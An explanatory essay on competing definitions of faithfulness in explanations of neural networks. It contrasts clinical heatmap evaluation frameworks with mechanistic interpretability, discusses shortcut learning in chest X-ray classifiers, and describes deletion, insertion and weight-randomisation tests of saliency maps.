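# Competing definitions of faithfulness in explanations of neural network behaviour

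## Explanations, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a neural network is faithful when it accurately reflects how the network reaches its output, and plausible when people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025) illustrates this with a flawed medical classifier that labels scans as healthy or sick using patient information written in the background of the image. A heatmap can be used to explain one of its decisions by scoring each part of the scan by its claimed importance to the output. If the heatmap highlighted the background text, it would be faithful, but a radiologist would find it absurd. If it highlighted the tumour instead, the radiologist would find it convincing even though the classifier had not based its decision on the tumour.

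Networks in published research have come close to this. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied chest X-rays from several hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, where the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. A network correctly identified the hospital in 22,050 of 22,062 images from the National Institutes of Health. When the researchers built training sets with a tenfold difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals, the resulting networks did better on new images from those hospitals but not on images from a third hospital system.

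DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, traced such a shortcut to specific parts of the image. They trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors, with positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections also separated sick from healthy. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the patient is which. These markers differed in style between the two collections. To check whether they affected the predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19,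 the other one lowered them, and the effect was significantly larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size. The heatmaps that highlighted the markers looked medically wrong, but they correctly identified something the network was using.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists chest drains in X-rays and surgical markings on skin as other cues of this kind. It also mentions signals that no human can see, such as the unknown features of medical images that let a network predict a patient's race. A faithful heatmap of such a signal might mean nothing to a doctor.

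According to *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li et al., 2022), doctors judge a model's suggestion partly by whether the explanation looks reasonable, and they assume that the explanation shows how the model reached its suggestion. They may therefore reject a correct suggestion if a poor explanation method produces a picture that makes no sense. They may also accept a wrong suggestion if developers chose the method for its convincing pictures.

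### Networks, heatmaps and circuits

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. An image enters as a grid of brightness values, and a text as lists of numbers that represent its words or pieces of words. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored constants called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum (such as replacing negative sums with zero) and passes the results on. The last layer produces the output, which is a probability for each category (such as pneumonia) in an image classifier, or for each possible next word in a language model. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs fit.

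A network's activations are the numbers its layers compute. Anyone with a copy of the network can print all of its activations and weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out how odd it is that researchers know the parts completely and can repeat any experiment exactly, yet still do not know how the whole network performs its task.

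Heatmaps relate a network's output to regions of the input image. One simple way to make a heatmap is to cover the image patch by patch and record how much the output changes each time. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. Both approaches give each region a score, but they don't describe the computation between the pixels and the output.

A circuit is a claim about that computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) represents the network as a graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of neurons and *E* the set of weighted connections between them. A circuit is a smaller graph *C* = (*V*<sub>C</sub>, *E*<sub>C</sub>), with *V*<sub>C</sub> ⊆ *V* and *E*<sub>C</sub> ⊆ *E*, that carries out a particular task. In a well-known example, a language model given the text "ABABA" can predict "B", partly because of two attention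 heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. One head helps to locate an earlier "A", and the other picks up whatever came after it.

Researchers test a claim like this by ablation, which means replacing a chosen activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and seeing how the output changes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) calls a circuit faithful if ablating every connection outside it does not change the model's behaviour on the task.

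### Two fields and their readers

Clinical explainable AI brings together medical-imaging researchers, doctors and regulators. Lago and colleagues work at the US Food and Drug Administration. Jin and colleagues based their guidelines partly on a study in which 30 neurosurgeons tried a prototype for grading gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The models are usually diagnostic image classifiers, and the explanations are usually heatmaps. These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the network has been trained. Lago and colleagues explicitly define a good explanation from the standpoint of clinicians rather than the people who build the model.

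Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, much as a programmer reconstructs source code from a compiled program. *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the field, traces the term to Chris Olah, whose group at OpenAI began publishing on circuits in 2020. Olah wanted a name that would distinguish circuit analysis from saliency heatmaps, which were meeting growing scepticism. The first circuits came from vision models, and the work shifted to language models in 2021. By then several of the researchers were at the AI company Anthropic, and many of the people who joined them came from AI safety.

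Their readers are mostly other researchers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they want to explain networks themselves, particularly how networks handle inputs absent from their training data, and that applications such as medical diagnosis are secondary. For example, a radiologist using the classifier that relies on background text needs to know whether to disregard its output, and the heatmap on the text is enough to decide that. A mechanistic researcher would ask which activations respond to the lettering and how they feed into the diagnosis, which the heatmap does little to explain.

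### What Jacovi and Goldberg separated

Both fields draw their basic vocabulary from research on language-processing systems, above all from an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They complained that researchers repeatedly conflated plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg took the distinction from earlier work, but added the requirements that every evaluation state which of the two it measures and that tests of faithfulness not involve human judgement.

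Their simplest example is a system with an extra component that writes a sentence justifying each decision. Developers train that component on justifications written by people, so it learns to write similar ones, but nothing in the training ties its sentences to how the system made the decision. They also imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason for it. If the reason is plausible but unfaithful, this may be the worst case, since the judge will treat it as the model's actual reason.

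Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that models described as "inherently interpretable", whose designers build the explanation in, have to pass the same tests as post-hoc methods. Attention weights are a cautionary example. In some language models, these numbers govern how much each word draws on each other word. For a while many researchers took them to be explanations in their own right, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

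The habit they objected to has been common. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a systematic review by Nauta and colleagues of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that each proposed a new explanation method. Plausibility was the most common criterion, measured in 68 of the 181 papers that included any quantitative evaluation.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

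A definition of faithfulness that refers to a model's reasoning process does not specify how to observe that process. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore examined what researchers did when they claimed to test faithfulness, and found that this work relied on three assumptions. They described the assumptions as they appear in the literature and left the question of whether they are true for later.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. By the same logic, two pupils who give identical answers to every multiplication question must be working them out in the same way, although one may have memorised the tables while the other adds repeatedly. Researchers draw two tests from the assumption. In the first, they build two models that make the same decisions and reject an explanation method that explains them differently.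 In the second, used when the explanation is itself a small model such as a decision tree, they count how often it makes the same decisions as the original and treat every mismatch as evidence against it.

The second test is safer than the first because it relies only on the assumption that the same reasoning gives the same answers, so different answers show different reasoning. The first relies on the converse, that the same answers come from the same reasoning, and the two pupils are a counterexample. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement in the steps explanatory faithfulness.

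The prediction assumption is that, on similar inputs, a single model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If a loan officer rejected two applicants with nearly identical files, but cited low income for one and a short employment history for the other, most people would suspect that at least one of the stated reasons was not the real one. The corresponding test makes a small change to an input that leaves the output unchanged. If the explanation changes a lot, that counts against the explanation method. As Jacovi and Goldberg note, this test is better at refuting a method than at supporting it. One bad pair of inputs can refute a method, but supporting it would require checking a huge number of pairs. The test is also hard to apply to text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel's colour can.

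The linearity assumption is the one that heatmaps depend on. Some parts of the input matter more than others, it says, and each part contributes independently of the rest. A shopping bill works like this. Each item adds its own price whatever else is in the basket, so one can score the items separately and check a score by taking the item out. Researchers check heatmaps in the same way, erasing the regions with the highest scores to see whether the output changes, or those with the lowest to see whether it stays put. If the classifier in the opening example puts the probability of disease at 0.95, and this falls to 0.50 without the background text but only to 0.94 without the tumour, the heatmap on the text has passed. (The figures are invented.)

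A heatmap that scores each input separately assumes that the inputs contribute independently, like items on a shopping bill. This assumption fails for a safe that needs two keys. Removing either key keeps the safe shut, so testing them one at a time makes each look responsible for the whole result. If the safe instead needs one key and there are two copies, it still opens when either copy is removed, so both look worthless. A network that combines its inputs in such ways has no correct list of separate scores. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the independence assumption has come under justified scrutiny, and they decline to endorse it.

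### Degrees of faithfulness

Researchers had mostly used these assumptions to show that a method is not faithful, by finding a case where it violates one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg expected such attempts to keep succeeding, because an explanation is an approximation and so leaves information out. Suppose that a network performs 1,000 different computations on 1,000 inputs, and that an explanation method can produce only 100 different explanations. At least one explanation must then stand for ten or more computations, and it cannot match all of them exactly. A determined critic can therefore find an input for which the explanation is inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", and a test that every method fails does not help anyone choose between methods.

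They asked instead for degrees of faithfulness, and for a way to say when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. The degree might vary by model and task. The same method could work well for a model that judges whether a film review is favourable but badly for one that answers questions. It might also vary across inputs, so that a user could rely on the explanation of one decision, or of a group of similar ones, without trusting the method everywhere. They left the choice of scale as a challenge for other researchers.

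Clinical and mechanistic researchers both adopted the definition. Jin and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg to support their criterion of truthfulness, and *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) cites the same paper when it calls for explanations that are faithful and whose plausibility doctors can judge. In mechanistic work, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) cite Jacovi and Goldberg for the definition of faithfulness, and *Causal Abstraction* also cites them for the view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

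The two fields then supplied different scales for faithfulness. Clinical papers commonly erase parts of the image in order of their heatmap scores and measure how fast the model's performance falls. One mechanistic measure is interchange intervention accuracy, which Asiaee (2026) describes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* as a graded faithfulness metric. Researchers copy activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another and count how often the output changes in the way their explanation predicts. *Causal Abstraction* holds that the correct measure will depend on the situation, and does not try to choose one.

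## The clinical definition of a good explanation

Lago and colleagues point out that the vast majority of AI models now deployed in healthcare assist a doctor, so their effect on patients depends on both the output and how the doctor interprets it. An explanation cannot inform a decision if the doctor doesn't understand it or receives it after having to act. For example, a complete printout of a network's activations would be faithful, but no radiologist could use it.

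Even modest amounts of detail can slow people down. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment by Fuxin and colleagues on structured attention graphs, a more elaborate alternative to heatmaps. Participants took an average of 140% longer to study these graphs and answer questions, whereas ordinary heatmaps did not slow them down. When the researchers changed the display by adding interactive arrows that picked out similar images, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%.

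Clinical researchers treat faithfulness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. They disagree about where it ranks among the other requirements, and some of their critics doubt that a medical model needs an explanation at all.

### Truthfulness before plausibility

Jin and colleagues wrote their guidelines for a developer who has dozens of explanation methods to choose from and wants one that suits doctors. The developer first chooses a form of explanation, such as a heatmap or a set of similar cases, and then a technique for producing it.

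Two of the five criteria concern the explanation's form. Understandability means that doctors can follow the explanation without knowing anything about machine learning. Developers can check this with little effort by sketching possible explanations and showing them to doctors. Clinical relevance means that the explanation fits the way doctors reason. A doctor interpreting a scan finds the important features, identifies what is wrong with them, and reasons from them to a diagnosis. A heatmap helps only with finding the features, because it marks a place without describing the abnormality there. The neurosurgeons in the study easily understood what a heatmap was, but the highlighted areas confused them even when those areas matched their own knowledge.

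The other three criteria govern the technique. One of them is truthfulness, the guidelines' word for faithfulness: "An explanation should truthfully reflect the model decision process." Jin and colleagues call this the fundamental requirement and want developers to establish it before they consider plausibility. Doctors check the model by judging whether its explanation is reasonable, and this check is worthless if the explanation does not come from what the model did. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, adds that users need faithful explanations to judge accurately when the model works and when it fails.

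The fourth criterion, informative plausibility, requires explanations to look reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when the model is wrong.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier is right in 80 of 100 cases. Method A gives a reasonable-looking heatmap in 72 of the 80 correct cases and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. When a doctor sees a reasonable-looking heatmap from method A, the classifier is right in 72 of 90 cases, or 80%, the same as without the heatmap. Method B gives a reasonable-looking heatmap in 64 of the correct cases and 4 of the wrong ones. A reasonable-looking heatmap then raises the chance that the classifier is right to 64 in 68, or 94%, and an unreasonable one lowers it to 16 in 32, or 50%. Only method B helps the doctor judge whether the classifier is right, but a developer who selected for plausibility alone would choose method A, because its heatmaps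 look reasonable in 90 cases rather than 68.

Jin and colleagues tell developers to optimise for truthfulness, and to measure plausibility only to test whether it provides information about the model's mistakes. They also do not treat doctors' markings of the important regions as the ground truth for an explanation, because a truthful explanation that contradicts the markings may have exposed a flaw in the model or a medical pattern that nobody had noticed.

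The last criterion is computational efficiency, because some clinical decisions must be made quickly. On a brain-tumour task, the methods the researchers timed took from under a second to about 37 minutes per heatmap.

The guidelines do not specify how truthful an explanation must be. Jin and colleagues judged all 16 heatmap methods they tried inadequate for clinical use, but they acknowledge that no benchmark exists and that the required level may depend on the task and its clinical importance.

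### Plausibility before fidelity

Lago and colleagues, who published the final version of their framework in January 2026, objected that the guidelines involve people in most of the measurements. That is a burden for the companies that make medical devices and for the regulators who review them. Their own framework has four criteria, and only the last requires new studies with doctors. They assess the criteria in this order:

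1. Consistency: the method gives similar explanations when the image changes slightly, for instance because the patient moved or the scanner used a lower dose of radiation.
2. Plausibility: the explanation agrees with what experts have marked as relevant, such as the location of a lesion.
3. Fidelity: the explanation agrees with the mechanisms that the model used to reach its output.
4. Usefulness: the explanation helps the user perform the task better or faster.

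The order saves money, since a method that fails on existing data never takes up doctors' time. Developers can compute both plausibility and fidelity from existing data, however, so cost doesn't explain why plausibility comes first. Lago and colleagues put it first because an implausible explanation may lack meaningful insight "regardless of its connection to the model's internal mechanisms". The fidelity test then catches explanations that convince experts but misrepresent the model.

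This order fits badly with Lago and colleagues' example of the classifier that reads background text, because a faithful heatmap of that classifier scores low on plausibility. A developer who followed the order strictly would discard the method before testing its fidelity, and might never learn that the heatmap was right and the classifier was at fault. Lago and colleagues also write that developers should evaluate plausibility and fidelity independently, which would avoid the problem, but they do not reconcile this with the rule that a method must pass each test before it reaches the doctors.

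If a method has to pass every test, the order of the tests affects how much the developer learns about methods that fail, but not which methods pass. The deeper disagreement with Jin and colleagues is over whether agreement with experts should be a test at all. Lago and colleagues treat the experts' markings as ground truth and penalise a method for departing from them. But a faithful method applied to a bad model will often depart from the markings, so its low score partly reflects the model's quality.

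Consistency has a similar weakness. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly consistent but reveal nothing about the model. Conversely, if rotating the image slightly makes the network rely on different features, a faithful heatmap should change too, even if the diagnosis stays the same.

Lago and colleagues set no thresholds in their framework, leaving others to define and justify one for each application. They expect consistency to matter most in some applications and fidelity in others. If a manufacturer reported a 40% overlap between its heatmaps and the experts' markings, neither the manufacturer nor a hospital could use the framework to judge whether that was good enough.

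The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but the article carries a disclaimer that it reflects their own views and does not represent the agency's views or policy. The framework is a research proposal, and manufacturers do not have to meet it to get a device approved.

### Evidence and its interpretation

Both of these frameworks score an explanation as a single object. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) divides it into evidence, which is any information that comes from the model, and interpretation, which is the meaning that people attach to the evidence. An explanation is the result of applying an interpretation to some evidence.

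They start from a formal description of a model as a chain of *N* steps. If *x* is the input and *ŷ* the output, then

*ŷ* = (*f*<sub>N</sub> ∘ … ∘ *f*<sub>2</sub> ∘ *f*<sub>1</sub>)(*x*),

where *f*<sub>i</sub> is the function that the model learned at step *i*, and the circles mean that each function acts on the result of the one before it, starting with *f*<sub>1</sub>. Training selects one function at each step from a large number of possible ones, and different selections can lead to the same output. A model could tell zebras from salmon by their stripes and gills, or by the savanna and the river behind them. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell which of these the model learned.

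For a pneumonia classifier, the evidence might be a set of numbers measuring how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Anyone with the model can recalculate them, so there is little to dispute. "The model diagnosed pneumonia because of this patch of lung" is an interpretation of those numbers, and it can be false even if every number is correct. Rizzo and colleagues call an interpretation faithful if it matches how the model uses the evidence in its reasoning. Separating evidence from interpretation is useful for attention weights, for example, because they do take part in the model's computation and the controversy was over how to interpret them.

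Rizzo and colleagues rank faithfulness above plausibility more bluntly than the other two frameworks do. They want faithfulness built into explanation methods, particularly in biomedicine, and describe plausibility as "important, yet not indispensable". They also distinguish explaining a model from explaining the data, or the world behind the data. Heatmaps make these easy to confuse. A radiologist may take a bright patch to mean "the disease is here", when the method can support at most the claim that "the output depends on this area".

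Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, distinguish two properties that an explanation of a tissue slide should have. Causal validity is internal to the model and depends on whether covering the highlighted region changes the prediction. Causability is external and depends on whether the explanation helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding, judged by expert agreement and established tumour-grading criteria. In a model that grades prostate cancer, a heatmap highlighting the edge of the slide might have high causal validity but low causability. A heatmap highlighting glands whose structure pathologists associate with high-grade cancer would have high causability whether or not the model used them. Innani and colleagues hold that clinical trust requires both properties.

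Their version of faithfulness requires only that altering a region alters the prediction, and they explicitly do not assume that an explanation reveals the model's true internal reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition was about that reasoning. A clinical paper can therefore cite the definition but test whether the highlighted part of the image influences the output, which is a weaker property.

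A 2026 framework by Savage and colleagues, in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, distinguishes two ways a feature can influence a prediction, by being sufficient for it or by being necessary for it. A cloudy area in a lung is sufficient if the model still predicts pneumonia from that area alone, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. If a scan has two cloudy areas and each is sufficient, neither is necessary. Two heatmaps of the same scan could therefore highlight different regions and both be correct, if one shows sufficient features and the other shows necessary ones.

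Savage and colleagues require a good explanation to be technically robust, adapted to the user, and suited to the clinical task. Robustness comes first, and includes checking that an explanation changes when the model does. Suitability for the task has no direct counterpart in the definition of faithfulness. For example, a surgeon planning a biopsy needs a location, while a doctor monitoring a widening aorta needs a measurement. Estimating the age of a child's bones from an X-ray depends on many findings, so comparison with other cases may help more than a heatmap. For a simple task, a box around the abnormality may be enough.

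### Whether medical models need explanations

Babic, Cohen and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that enthusiasm for explainable AI in healthcare was overstated. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they distinguished interpretable models, whose workings are simple enough to follow, from explainable ones, where a second, simpler function approximates the outputs of a black box that still makes the decisions. A doctor who reads the simpler function gets a false impression of understanding the model, which Babic and colleagues called "ersatz understanding".

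They also objected that changing a few pixels can produce a contradictory explanation, which would rightly make a doctor suspicious. They added that explanations do little for accountability, because a medical system may contain several black boxes, and an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each. When the reasons for a decision matter in themselves, such as when a hospital has more kidney patients than dialysis machines, they recommended using an interpretable model from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

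The complaint about ersatz understanding applies most directly to explanations that are themselves small models. It applies less directly to covering part of an X-ray and recording the new output, because that measurement comes from the original network. In Rizzo and colleagues' terms, the evidence is sound, although a doctor may still read too much into it.

In Innani and colleagues' summary, Ghassemi and colleagues made the related argument that current methods often give false hope when a doctor has to decide about an individual patient. Some professional opinion has moved in the same direction. The European Society for Medical Oncology convened 37 experts to agree on requirements for AI-based biomarkers, which are measurements that guide treatment. They classed performance, generalisability and the quality of the reference data as essential, and explainability as recommended. On this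 view, a tool that gives reproducible results and has succeeded in clinical trials can be worth adopting without an explanation of how it reaches each prediction.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Ghassemi, go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) and write about AI in general. They argue that if a simpler second model, used as a post-hoc explanation, were completely faithful to a black-box system, people could understand the system through that model, and it would no longer be a black box. As long as the system remains a black box, the explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They want to replace explanation with verification, in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Doctors could then rely on a system because it performs consistently, without claiming to understand it.

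The dilemma shows only that no post-hoc explanation of a black box can be complete, which Jacovi and Goldberg had already accepted when they asked for degrees of faithfulness. An incomplete explanation can still be correct about something important, and researchers can test whether it is. DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps of COVID-19 detectors left out almost everything about the networks' computation, but correctly showed that the networks relied on laterality markers.

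Rizzo and colleagues argue that nobody should deploy even the most accurate black box without some means of explaining it, because accuracy alone does not show whether the model learned meaningful features. Their example is a well-known image classifier that relied on snow in the background rather than on the animal. They want developers to plan for explanations from the beginning, as they would for any other software requirement.

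The chest X-ray studies support both sides. Testing on X-rays from other hospitals revealed that the networks performed worse there, without any need to explain their behaviour. But a drop in performance does not identify its cause, which developers need to know to repair a network or predict where else it will fail. Verification also depends on having the right test data. If every hospital in the test used the same style of marker, the results would look fine.

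The case for explanations is weaker when a doctor is treating one patient and wants to know whether a particular output is correct. Knowing that a network is right 95% of the time doesn't help the doctor identify the other 5% of cases, and the hope was that an implausible heatmap would. Jin and colleagues found that the heatmaps they tested could hardly do this, which agrees with Ghassemi's criticism. So the evidence supports using explanations to develop and audit models more than to help doctors decide whether to accept a single result.

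Innani and colleagues take what they call a middle position, that explanations are not always required but contribute strongly to trust when a technology is new, when the stakes are high and when a regulator is reviewing it. A model that predicts whether a patient will respond to a treatment may need strong explanatory evidence, while one that outlines cell nuclei may not, because a pathologist can inspect the outlines directly. The systematic review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, published in 2026, likewise advises doctors to treat explanations as information that supports a decision, not as proof that a model is safe. It also found that explainability dominated the studies it covered, with comparatively little work on fairness, privacy, uncertainty and clinical trust.

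Even Afroogh and colleagues support one kind of explanation, which they call model-centred interpretability. It is faithful technical analysis of a model, without claims about the disease or the wider world. Their glossary describes mechanistic interpretability in similar terms. They object to presenting the results of such analysis to patients and doctors as reasons to trust the model.

### What clinicians ask for

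Surveys of doctors give some support to each camp. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees at one university's hospitals. Forty-two of the 46 agreed that explainability was a prerequisite for trusting a model. But when they ranked what they would consider in judging a model's output, the model's performance came first, its confidence second and the quality of its explanations third. Most also said that a model that consistently matched radiologists but offered no explanation could still have a place in their work.

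These answers are hard to reconcile if "prerequisite" has its usual meaning. Perhaps respondents were willing to use a model that they did not fully trust. Most also considered validation crucial, with 78% saying so of testing at other sites and 74% of prospective studies, which follow new patients instead of using old records.

Most respondents also said that an explainable model should base its predictions on relevant features. This was the most common answer, given by 86% of the senior radiologists and 70% of the trainees, followed closely by heatmaps, at 79% and 65%. But relying on relevant features is a property of the model, so an explanation method cannot provide it. Even a faithful explanation of a network that relies on hospital markers would not satisfy these radiologists. When the researchers asked whether an explainable model would be better at revealing bias, half of the senior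 radiologists said yes and the other half were unsure.

Among the senior radiologists, 86% wanted explanations to use the profession's standard scoring systems, such as the scale for reporting breast scans. None of the trainees chose that option, which surprised Ketabi and colleagues. The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents, but they suggest that one explanation may not suit all doctors.

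*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by reanalysing interviews held in the Netherlands in 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts about clinical decision support systems. The experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about what to do with an output and how to fit it into their existing work. Their needs varied with their role and clinical setting, and some developed a practical feel for a system by experimenting with it.

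Sixteen interviews in one country cannot establish what clinicians in general want, and the systems discussed were not limited to medical imaging. Still, the clinicians mostly asked for useful explanations, and few of the tests of faithfulness would show whether an explanation is useful. Mingels also found that clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but reported having little legal or organisational support when a system was uncertain or wrong. If doctors leave that responsibility to others, hospitals, manufacturers and regulators have to establish whether an explanation is faithful before doctors see it.

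## Testing heatmaps against the model

Asking doctors whether a heatmap looks right cannot establish that it is faithful, because doctors do not know what the network computed. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that an unexpected heatmap may come from a faulty explanation method or a flawed network, and that a person looking at it cannot confidently say which.

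Researchers therefore test heatmaps by changing the image, the weights or the training data and checking whether the output and the heatmap change as they should.

### Removing the image piece by piece

The most common experiment is the deletion test. A researcher records the probability that the network gives to its diagnosis, then covers the patches one by one, from the highest heatmap score to the lowest, and records the probability after each. The researcher then plots the probabilities and measures the area under the curve. If the highest-scoring patches are the ones the network relied on, the probability falls early and the area is small.

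Suppose, with invented figures, that a scan has four patches and the network gives disease a probability of 0.90.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.6125 |

Each patch is a quarter of the image, so the area is a quarter of the sum of the average heights between steps. For the heatmap's order, the area is 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.375.

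The insertion test instead starts from a blank image and adds patches, the highest-scoring first, so a large area is good. If the probability in the same example rose from 0.10 to 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90, the area would be 0.675. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the two tests in *RISE* because researchers were mostly comparing heatmaps with boxes people had drawn around objects, and such boxes cannot show what caused a network's decision.

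Deletion and insertion can rank methods differently. *StoneXAI-Net*, a study of kidney stones on CT scans, compared several methods, including Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the activations in a late layer, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up each pixel's influence as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. Grad-CAM did better on deletion (0.796 against 0.883, where lower is better), but Integrated Gradients did better on insertion (0.835 against 0.715, where higher is better). *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives one reason for such differences. Insertion favours spread-out heatmaps because they bring in secondary evidence sooner. The paper recommends deletion, which at least starts near a real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank.

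A deletion area means little by itself, because it also depends on how widely the evidence is spread across the image. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* reports deletion areas of 0.331 for glaucoma and 0.640 for cataract, from five photographs of each. Glaucoma damages a small area where the optic nerve enters the eye, whereas a cataract can blur the whole photograph. Even a perfect heatmap of a cataract might have a large deletion area, because no single patch matters much.

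Jin and colleagues dealt with this in 2022 by subtracting each method's area from the area for a random order. In the example above the difference is 0.2375, and a method no better than chance would score zero. They measured the network's performance over a whole test set, not its probability for one image, and got the random order by shuffling each method's own heatmaps, repeating this 15 times.

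They applied the test to 16 heatmap methods. The first task was grading gliomas from four types of MRI scan. The five networks they trained differed only in their random starting weights and averaged 89% accuracy. The best five methods beat the random order by about 0.5, while the worst, feature permutation, averaged −0.03. In one network, the area was 0.87 for the random order and 0.18 for Shapley value sampling, which estimates the importance of each region by removing many combinations of regions.

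The second task was detecting tears in the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. Jin and colleagues tried 12 of the methods on it, and none did better than chance, with average scores between −0.05 and 0.00. The ranking of methods on one task did not significantly predict their ranking on the other, so a developer cannot assume that a method that worked on the brain task will work on the knee task.

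Jin and colleagues also checked whether the heatmaps gave the right weight to each type of scan. They measured the true weights with Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. In an invented example, a network is 50% accurate when two types of scan are both blanked out, 80% with only the first available, 70% with only the second and 90% with both. The first type adds 30 points by itself and 20 when the second is present, an average of 25. The second adds 20 or 10, an average of 15. These averages divide the full 40-point gain between the two types, and a faithful heatmap should give more of its total score to the first. On gliomas, the heatmaps' rankings of the scans had average correlations of 0.46 to 0.72 with the true ranking. On knees the correlations ran from −0.52 to 0.35, so some methods tended to favour the wrong scans.

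### Randomising the weights

A network's weights contain what it learned in training. If a heatmap stays the same when the weights change, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into the parameter randomisation test. They illustrate it with the function

*f*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>,

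where the sensitivity of the output to each input is simply that input's weight. If the weights are 3 and 1, the explanation is (3, 1). If a researcher replaces them with −2 and 5, the explanation has to become (−2, 5).

Researchers make a heatmap for a trained network, replace the network's weights with random numbers and make the heatmap again. They can randomise the whole network at once, work through it layer by layer, or randomise only one layer. They then compare the two heatmaps, for example by correlating the ranks of their pixels. A correlation near 1 means that the heatmap method has failed the test. In a companion test, they train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it has no real pattern to learn, and check that its heatmaps differ from those of the original network.

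According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did not depend on the weights or on the training data. This method discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels. Yet Jin and colleagues identified it as the best method on the glioma task, where it beat the random order by 0.53.

One possible explanation is that guided backpropagation mostly traces edges. Its heatmap would then look much the same whatever the network's weights were. But tumours have conspicuous edges, so if the network happened to rely on the tumour, covering those edges would still lower its accuracy, and the method would pass the deletion test by coincidence.

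*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on guided backpropagation, having found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. If an image contains one prominent object, the heatmaps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. To avoid this, the researchers made images with several objects and trained one network to identify a shape and another to identify a digit in the same image. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined each network's answer, and its heatmaps for the trained networks differed from those for a random one. Both it and ordinary backpropagation passed this modified test.

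A method can also pass the randomisation test without being faithful. A method that ranked every pixel correctly and then reversed the ranking would pass, because its heatmaps would change whenever the weights did, but it would mark the most important pixels as the least important. The test can only rule methods out, and if *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* is right, it sometimes does so wrongly.

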